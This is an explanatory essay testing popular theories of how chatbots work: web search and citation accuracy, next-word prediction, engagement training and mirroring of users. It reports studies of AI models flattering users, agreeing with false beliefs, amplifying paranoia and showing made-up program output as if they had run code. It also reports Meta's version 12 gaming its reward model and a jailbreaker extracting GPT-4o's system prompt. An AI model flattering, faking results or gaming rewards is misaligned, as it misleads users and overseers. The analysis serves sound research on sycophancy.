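When a chatbot searches, the lookup theory is much closer to the truth. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it sent about three queries per prompt and got back 43 web addresses on average. The pages a chatbot finds depend on its search engine. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's.

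The cited pages are nearly always real. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model with search switched on was asked 651 questions repeatedly. All 22,315 addresses the model cited were among its search results. Amani and colleagues found that only 1 to 2 percent of citations were invented.

A chatbot can link to a real, relevant page that doesn't contain the claim beside the link. The model writes its reply using both its weights and the text in its context window, and the software doesn't force each sentence to match the link beside it. Amani and colleagues broke replies into single claims and had a language model check each one against the pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46 percent of cases. Some of the other claims were supported by a different link in the reply, or by a page the chatbot had retrieved but not cited.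 At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any retrieved page. In ChatGPT's replies, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them.

Searching doesn't always make answers more accurate, either. On prompts that led GPT-5.3-chat to search, its accuracy score was 3.50 with search and 2.81 with search disabled. Searching slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, from 3.41 to 3.29. These scores also come from a language model, and human raters came within one point of its scores only 67 to 77 percent of the time. Naboulsi cites error rates of 17 to 33 percent for commercial legal research tools, even though they query a database of court cases before they answer.

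### How often chatbots search

To measure how often chatbots search the web, Amani and colleagues counted how many replies in the donated conversations involved a search. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company.

| Product | Replies with web search in donated conversations | Searches on the same 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1% | 14.0% (GPT-5.3-chat) |
| Claude | 2.6% | 82.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
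| Grok | 5.6% | 76.6% (Grok-4.3) |
| DeepSeek | 4.8% | 58.4% (DeepSeek-v4-flash) |

The figures for donated conversations average over a period when search became more common, so they probably understate current use. The 1,000 prompts were all opening messages, and the researchers sent them through the companies' developer interfaces rather than the apps. Even so, the gap between 14 and 82.5 percent on identical prompts is large. Standing instructions explain some of the variation between models. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

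Marketing firms, which want to know when chatbots cite their clients, have produced very different estimates of how often ChatGPT searches the web. Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* reports a Semrush study in which ChatGPT searched on 34.5 percent of US queries, down from 46 percent in late 2024. This decline contradicts the rising trend in the donated conversations. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat* reports that the share of sessions with search varied between 15 and 66.3 percent over the same study. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* cites an estimate that only 7 percent of ChatGPT's US responses include citations. These studies counted different things (queries, sessions and replies with links) among different users.

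The type of question is probably a better guide to whether a chatbot will search the web than any average search rate. In cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study*, a test from August 2026, ChatGPT searched in 268 of 310 responses to commercial prompts but in only 3 of 324 responses to informational ones. cloro is a vendor and used just 100 prompts, but the difference is too large to be chance. ChatGPT will probably search if asked to compare phones, but probably not if asked how vaccines work.

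Links are a useful clue to whether a chatbot looked its answer up. *What Drives AI Citations?* compared ChatGPT's answers with whether the model searched when given the same question in a separate run. If it hadn't searched in that run, 83 percent of the answers had no citation, compared with 7 percent if it had.

Still, people often expect their chatbot to do things it can't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot couldn't open web pages, run programs or remember earlier chats, but users gave it links to datasets and asked it to run their code. The researchers agreed on a likely misconception in 50 conversations. The most common kind, with 20 cases, was about web access.

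Sometimes the chatbot's reply made the misconception look correct. When one user asked for the exponential of 75 percent, the chatbot wrote a short program followed by what looked like its output, 2.117. The value was right, but the chatbot had not run the program.

These conversations are only indirect evidence of what people believed, since a user may paste in a link just to see what happens. Researchers who hadn't helped choose the 50 conversations agreed only modestly with the labels. Many of the same requests would be sensible today with a chatbot that can search and run code.

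### "It only guesses the next word"

The claim that a chatbot only guesses the next word explains less than it seems to, although it is the usual correction to the lookup theory and the right answer in the Searchlight survey.

Producing text one word at a time doesn't explain hallucination. The proof about hallucination by Kalai and colleagues applies to any model fitted to the patterns of a language, whether or not it works word by word. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

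"Guessing" also suggests that there is a right next word. There is one in pretraining, because the training text already exists. But after reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities no longer simply estimate how a document would continue.

Next-word prediction can solve more problems when the model writes out its reasoning first. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Counting letters is hard for the model because it receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1 was built from the same pretrained model and also generates one token at a time, but it was trained to reason. It wrote the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, one.

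Tools extend this further. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots' search queries became more specific from one round to the next, as the models added dates, places and names, some of them from earlier results. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions to mathematical problems, a program scores them, and the best ones feed into the next round. Across 67 problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Nobody could have looked up those improvements, because they didn't exist yet, and anyone who reasoned from "it only guesses the next word" would have predicted failure. Lin credits the combination of model and checker rather than the model alone, and expects it to work best where a program can check the answers.

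The correction doesn't help people much with individual answers either. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search and The Effect of Interface Transparency* (2025), Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and watched them search with a chatbot. Most were highly educated and rated their technical knowledge as high. Many could describe a statistical model trained on a large body of text, but when they talked about a particular search, they often described the chatbot as retrieving information from a database. One participant said that the system calculates the next word from its training data, but later said that it finds resources in "this database" and assembles a response.

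The researchers also tested whether the interface could correct such ideas. All four versions of their chatbot searched the web. The first showed only the answer, the second added its sources, the third also showed the search query, and the fourth added a label saying whether the answer appeared in the sources. Average satisfaction was 5.00, 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 out of 7, respectively. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so the lower scores for the later versions may reflect tiredness or an earlier bad answer rather than the added information.

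Participants liked the source links and often opened them, but most didn't conclude from them that the chatbot had searched the web. Some had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer. Three participants who already knew more about these systems did conclude that it had searched, two of them only after seeing the search query next to the links.

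## Is it trained to keep people talking?

Many people have noticed that ChatGPT flatters them, and on Reddit they argue about why. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a community with 11.2 million members. The posts date from July to December 2025.

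Some users blamed RLHF, arguing that people who rate answers like to see their own views confirmed, so the model learns to confirm them. Others thought OpenAI had made a business decision to keep people engaged and attract subscribers, and one compared it to the design of social networks. Another pointed to an instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt to match the user's tone. Others blamed users, either because the chatbot reflects whatever they bring to it or because everyone's taste for praise has shaped it over time.

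Noshin and colleagues give percentages for some of these themes, but the figures don't show how common any theory is. The researchers searched Reddit for 73 terms they had extracted from academic papers. The terms included "flattery" and "sycophantic", but also "letter", "press", "political" and "conversation", so the searches probably returned many posts unrelated to flattery. The researchers then counted themes by matching the text against word lists. RLHF came to 0.05 percent of the discussion, which would be about 70 posts and comments. The count could easily miss someone who gave much the same explanation in other words, such as that OpenAI had trained the chatbot on people's likes. The researchers call these numbers estimates rather than true prevalence, and they give none for the business theory.

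The idea that a chatbot is trained to keep people talking combines three claims, each needing different evidence. Developers might reward the model during training for longer conversations or more visits. They might train several versions and release the one that brings people back most often. Or training the model on people's approval might lead it to flatter them, without anyone at the company intending it.

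### Companion apps

Some companies do train chatbots for engagement, and have published their methods. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on the app's conversations to predict whether a reply would keep the user chatting. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest.

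Adding the reward model to the chatbot made conversations up to 70 percent longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30 percent. The researchers assumed that people who keep writing are enjoying themselves. But someone asking for a straight answer for the fifth time also keeps writing, and a label based on whether the user replied doesn't distinguish between them.

Meta went further and retrained the model itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and says Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Developers can't adjust a model's weights directly against a statistic such as weekly use, so Meta used stand-ins. Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Other models predicted whether a user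 would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and Meta used those predictions to select training examples.

Meta tested each new version on a random group of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (how much active users interacted with them).

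The exception was version 12. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on samples of user traffic, an unusually high rate, yet depth fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Training had produced replies that did better with the reward model than with people, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Even a company that openly trains for engagement can fail to increase it by optimizing too far for the reward model's scores.

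Nie and colleagues contrast these characters with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which they say aim mainly to be knowledgeable, helpful, truthful and harmless. This is one company's description of the industry, and it doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is better evidence on ChatGPT. It lists what the company considers when it chooses rewards: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. The list doesn't mention conversation length or return visits, but it ends with "and so on", so it doesn't rule them out.

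### How a mild preference becomes a habit

"Whether users like them" can be enough to produce flattery. Suppose that raters compare a flattering answer, A, with a plain answer, B, that is just as accurate. The usual way of training a reward model gives each answer a score, r, so that

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses the flattering one is 50 percent. If the flattering answer scores 0.4 higher, the probability rises to 60 percent, which is only a slight preference, since four in ten raters still choose the plain answer.

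Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens if training the chatbot towards these scores works perfectly. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number.) A small β means that the developer pushes hard towards the reward. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^4, or about 55. A model that began with an even split between flattering and plain answers would end up giving about 55 flattering answers for every plain one, which is 98 percent.

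The result depends heavily on β and on how often the model flattered people to begin with:

| Flattering answers before training | After mild training (β = 1) | After hard training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5% |

With β = 1, a model that started from an even split flatters people exactly as often as raters prefer flattery. The rise from 60 to 98 percent comes from stronger training, since the raters' preferences are the same in both columns. A model that almost never gives the flattering answer is hard to corrupt this way, as the bottom row shows, because the training has very little flattery to amplify.

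The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues make both assumptions and say that neither holds in deployed systems. The example also gives every flattering answer the same score and every plain answer the same lower score. Real scores vary within each group, and under hard training a few flattering answers with very high scores can lead the model to favor flattery even when plain answers score higher on average. The example also has only one reward, whereas companies combine several. It shows how a slight preference could become a strong habit, but the 98 percent is not an estimate for any actual chatbot.

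### What real preference data show

The argument also depends on raters preferring agreement. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in human preference data in 2023. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues then tested reward models that anyone can download. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In another, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores the reward models gave each set.

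Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and correction generally scored higher on the rest. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic where correction did. The Reddit users who blamed RLHF therefore had a real mechanism in mind, but RLHF doesn't always push towards flattery. Sycophancy increased overall in the one model that the researchers compared before and after reinforcement learning.

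These tests are limited because the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, which may differ from those it would give without that instruction. The tests also cover only one kind of sycophancy, agreeing with a false statement about history, so they provide little evidence about the opening compliments that annoyed so many people on Reddit.

It is also unclear why raters favour agreement. They may find a supportive answer kinder even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. If shared mistakes are part of the reason, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but the person who clicks a chatbot's thumbs-up button is usually the one who asked the question.

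Developers can train against the bias. One method subtracts points whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, because an answer can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections to it. Still, remedies exist, so "nobody intended it" is no longer a good explanation once a company has noticed the problem.

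### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

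In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May, explaining that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It also found that stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so in general.

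The formula above shows how a modest change in the mix of rewards could have such a visible effect. Suppose a model gives flattering and plain answers equally often, and the combined rewards score the flattering ones 0.1 lower. With β = 0.1, training would reduce the share of flattering answers to 27 percent. If adding thumbs-up data made them score 0.1 higher instead, the same training would raise their share to 73 percent. These numbers are invented, but the real change in rewards could also have been small.

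OpenAI had several chances to stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

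*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that several candidate versions reached the A/B test and that one known internally as HH performed best. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH as the April update despite objections from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much.

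This is good evidence that return visits influenced which version OpenAI released, but it doesn't show that the company used them as a reward in training, and the investigation doesn't report that it did. The employees who examined HH found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which agrees with OpenAI's own account. So the case supports two of the explanations from Reddit. Training on approval probably produced much of the flattery, and OpenAI's attention to usage figures contributed to its decision to release the model anyway.

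Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version of ChatGPT OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. That version dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI knew about the problem by then but accepted it, partly because this version was better at mathematics, science and programming.

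### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company's goal was not to hold people's attention. It said OpenAI cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It added that OpenAI also tracks whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", because that shows the product is useful enough to come back to.

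The two statements are compatible. A chatbot that answers a question in 20 seconds may bring someone back every day, while one that drags out every conversation may drive them away. OpenAI's denial therefore covers only the length of visits, not their number. People may also return because they got a good answer last time or because they want to hear their business plan praised again, and a count of daily users includes both.

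Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the metric to early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told them this was controversial among staff used to judging their work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure.

Usage stayed important to OpenAI after the GPT-4o episode. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it felt cold. The change suggests that OpenAI cared about more than usage. But in October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by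 the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality, which again makes it hard to separate what users want from what keeps them coming back.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than momentary approval. This would probably reduce shallow flattery, since people tire of it. How much it changes the incentives depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, which the company hasn't explained. If OpenAI measures whether people are still using ChatGPT a month later, its fix for training on approval would move it closer to training for engagement.

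Published rules of behaviour offer some protection, but less than their wording suggests. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out, but the company had no test for it before release. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note. Anthropic has also given Claude instructions about engagement, such as the since-deleted rules against inviting users to continue the conversation.

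OpenAI has made product changes too. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown reminders to take a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss them with one click on "Keep chatting", but a company that wanted only longer sessions would have no reason to show them.

### Subscriptions and advertising

The business theory usually treats attention as money, but for a chatbot this depends on who is paying. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and each message uses computing power, which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, calls the scarcest resource in AI in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Within a given month, a subscriber who talks less therefore costs less to serve. But the company needs that person to renew, and people who have made a habit of using ChatGPT are more likely to do so. Friar writes that as AI systems "move from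 novelty to habit", usage becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the economics.

Free users used to bring in no revenue unless they later subscribed, but advertising has changed this. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced a US test of ads for people on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans would stay free of ads. OpenAI promised to label ads, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing the answers' content. It also made its firmest statement on engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

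The ads started in February and spread quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which would now cover 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, Friar put the rate at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These rates are calculated by scaling up revenue from a short period to a full year, so a figure that includes the year's busiest shopping days may not last.

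Advertising is still a fairly small part of OpenAI's business. The company's total revenue was already running at more than $20 billion a year in 2025. Spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year in advertising revenue comes to less than $2 per person, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. For now, OpenAI has much more to gain from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that user a few more ads.

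The ads do give OpenAI a reason to want more conversations from free users, since each answer is another place to put one, but they give it a stronger reason to want conversations about things people might buy. According to OpenAI, most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on results such as sales. Under that system, ten minutes spent choosing a mattress could earn OpenAI much more than a long evening of chat about someone's childhood. OpenAI also says that it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. If advertising ever affects ChatGPT's answers, it is at least as likely to push users towards shopping as towards longer conversations.

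So far there is no public evidence that ads have influenced ChatGPT's training. Ads can't explain the flattery of 2025, because ChatGPT had none then, and the Reddit users who blamed a business decision wrote before the first ad appeared. Other companies face different pressures. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising elsewhere, said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026).

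## Does it just mirror the user?

Some users in the Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues collected blamed ChatGPT's flattery on the people typing. One wrote that AI is skilled at mirroring tone and reinforcing viewpoints, and that if your inputs contradict each other, its most reasonable response is to become a yes-man.

The weak form of the mirror theory is that a chatbot adapts to the user. The strong form is that it only gives back what the user puts in. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, but the strong form fails some fairly simple tests.

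People may also be more likely to see a chatbot as a mirror when they agree with its output. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied people using an AI tool that rephrases negative thoughts in more helpful ways. They experienced the tool as a mirror when its version was close to how they already saw things. Otherwise, it could seem like another self or a separate social actor.

A chatbot can mirror a user by copying their style, matching their emotion, explaining a subject from their viewpoint, or agreeing with their claims. It can do one of these without the others. For example, it can tell a user in their own slang that they are wrong, or describe a tax policy in conservative terms without endorsing it.

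### Why chatbots adapt

The model continues a text that includes the user's words, so it would adapt to them even without post-training, just as a text that begins in formal Spanish usually continues in formal Spanish. Training on raters' preferences can strengthen the effect, as can details stored from earlier chats. A company can also ask for mirroring in the system prompt.

OpenAI did instruct GPT-4o to mirror its users. The system prompt told the model to adapt to the user over the conversation and to "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". One Reddit user quoted the prompt as proof that GPT-4o's flattery was deliberate. OpenAI had not published the prompt, but Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the chatbot into revealing it. Willison (2025) compared the extracted prompt with its replacement, which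 dropped the line about the user's vibe and told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The quotation is probably genuine, because OpenAI later commented on the phrase. The Reddit user also had some reason to blame the phrase, since an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the company launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had since found an antidote. But Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase didn't cause the problem, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, it can't explain on its own why the flattery got worse in late April 2025.

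Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave another reason to doubt that one sentence was the cause. She said that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully (VentureBeat, 2025).

### Style and emotion

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured style matching in real ChatGPT conversations, using logs from the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. For a feature such as negation or a particular noun, the measure is

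convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

In English, when a user's message contained one of a set of common nouns, ChatGPT's reply was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain it too, a score of 0.442. Users repeated ChatGPT's nouns less, scoring 0.141, about the same as people talking to each other. On function words, such as articles and pronouns, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and users 0.035.

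Part of the noun result must come from staying on topic, since it is hard to answer a question about a car without mentioning the car. Staying on topic explains less of the difference in function words, which people mostly choose without noticing. ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages tested, but it did not consistently adapt more as a conversation went on. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) also found strong style matching when various models filled in turns of existing human conversations, so the matching isn't unique to ChatGPT.

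Evidence on whether chatbots mirror users' emotions comes mainly from companion apps. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversation screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023 and found that the chatbots closely followed users' emotions. But people choose which conversations to post, and half of these excerpts had five turns or fewer.

A chatbot can also change the emotion it matches. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes 300 conversations between GPT-4o-mini and simulated users with different levels of paranoia, in which each side's paranoia increased the other's. If real conversations can go the same way, the word "mirror" is too reassuring, because a mirror doesn't change what it reflects.

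### After two weeks of conversation

Most tests of sycophancy use short exchanges. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges each use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, in one continuous conversation. Each student sent 90 queries on average, and a typical conversation grew to about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the person asking in all ten. Each account ends with a question such as "Was I wrong?" In one, a traveller goes to a free hotel during a 17-hour delay and leaves behind a friend who has no visa and can't leave the airport. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers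 and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

The models answered with no context and with three kinds of context: machine-generated chats with nothing about the student, the student's own chats, and a short personality profile drawn from those chats. The profile included an instruction to use it in the reply. The last three columns show the change in percentage points, plus or minus one standard error.

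| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Unrelated chats | Student's own chats | Personality profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 ± 0.7 | +2.1 ± 2.7 | +32.7 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 ± 0.9 | +4.5 ± 2.0 | +16.4 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 ± 0.9 | +4.9 ± 3.5 | +2.8 ± 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 ± 1.3 | +11.7 ± 3.2 | +45.0 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 ± 1.8 | +24.7 ± 3.3 | −6.3 ± 3.6 |

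(Strictly, the last two columns are estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, but gender and politics made no significant difference.)

The profile had by far the largest effect on Gemini and Claude, but Claude barely changed when it had the student's full chats. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, although the profile had a small but significant effect of 5.8 points in a pooled version of the analysis. Llama became more agreeable with the chats but not with the profile. Its results are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 38 percent of the students' chats and 55 percent of the unrelated ones, and the researchers had to leave those out.

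This looks more like a general softening than mirroring, and long contexts or instructions to personalise bring it out in some models. Unrelated chats made three of the five models more agreeable, even though they contained no user to mirror. In the two models the researchers could check, agreement didn't depend on how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality. A model that mirrored its users should also give a self-critical person some criticism. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information about the student, but the profile test combined the two.

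They found something closer to real mirroring when they tested viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed and explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chats. The students then rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own politics. Adding the chats made no significant difference overall (+0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini).

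The chats did matter when the model could work out the student's politics from them, which is hard if someone has only asked for help with statistics. Compared with no inference, a very accurate one brought Claude's explanations about 0.4 points closer to the student's views, and GPT-4.1 Mini's about 0.25. Claude's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 45 percent of students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71 percent.

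The researchers built the profiles themselves because they had no access to the memory features of commercial chatbots. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT's own memory and custom instructions. When these contained opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, ChatGPT's answers to eight questions on other topics shifted towards the politics it had inferred. Its default answers, given with no information about the user, most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

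### The same question with a hint

One Reddit user tested ChatGPT with questions about bananas. The user wrote that if you ask whether bananas are an allergen and add that you felt unwell after eating one, ChatGPT will convince you never to touch one again. If you ask about their benefits and drawbacks, you get a balanced answer, which the user thought was because ChatGPT doesn't know what you want to hear. But a doctor would also answer these two questions differently, because feeling ill after eating a banana is relevant medical information.

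A fair test of mirroring keeps the question the same and changes only the hint about the user's opinion. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran this test in 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. The user either asked the question straight away or first revealed an opinion over several turns and then asked it in the same words. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10.

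Suppose the question is about pineapple on pizza, where 10 means strongly in favour. Without a hint about the user's opinion, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.5. It averaged 8.2 with users who had said they liked pineapple on pizza and 4.5 with those who had said they didn't. Its answers moved toward the user's opinion, but users who disliked pineapple on pizza still got an answer near the middle.

GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern on whether abortion should be legal. It averaged 6.8 without a hint, 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. The conservative users therefore got a compromise rather than their own opinion. Hints barely changed Claude's agreement with the scientific consensus on climate change, which scored 9.8 both without a hint and with strong sceptics, and 9.9 with people who firmly accepted the evidence.

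### What stays the same for different users

The strong form of the mirror theory predicts that any chatbot will adopt the user's view on any subject. The table shows how much each model's average answer differed between users with opposite views, and how often the model declined to take a position on abortion.

| Model | Pizza: difference in score | Climate change: difference in score | Abortion: no position taken |
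|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.1 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 92% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.7 | 1.57 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7 | 0.03 | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.03 | 78% |
| Gemma 4 | 7.6 | 0.53 | 100% |

All six models followed the user's opinion on pizza, but four of them hardly changed their positions on climate change. All six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it and kept pressing them. Every model faced the same scripted users, so the large differences in their responses on abortion must come from the models.

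The models did pick up the hints about users' politics. When Timoneda had the user ask the model where the user stood politically, every model answered correctly on average. Gemma still refused to take a position in all 900 of its abortion answers. Grok argued against strongly liberal users while they were still explaining their views, telling them that abortion needed restrictions. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Its answers therefore depended on who was asking, but they didn't mirror the user's views, because some of those conservative users got a liberal answer.

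Grok was the main exception on climate change. Its average fell from 9.6 without a hint to 6.8 with strong sceptics, and roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright. Grok's behaviour also changed between versions. Grok 3 averaged 9.2 when it took a position on abortion with strongly liberal users, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same script, depending on how often the user had pressed for an answer.

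The experiment used the developers' interfaces and locally run models, so it didn't test the effects of the consumer apps' system prompts and memory. A human coder's scores were within one point of the automatic ones for 78 percent of the answers checked, so scoring error could account for the small differences but not the large ones.

Chatbots also have habits of style that no individual user gave them. ChatGPT's references to goblins came from OpenAI's training. Reddit users with very different interests complain about the same opening compliments and closing offer ("Would you like me to...").

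A defender of the strong form could argue, with some justification, that the pizza answers show a chatbot that mirrors the user wherever company rules don't prevent it. Timoneda also takes the pizza result as evidence that political restraint is a policy rather than a lack of ability to adapt. But Grok averaged 7.8 in favour of pineapple when nobody had expressed a preference, so there was no user preference to mirror. A stable tendency like this counts against the strong form even if it isn't a sincere opinion.

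### Who is responsible for a bad answer?

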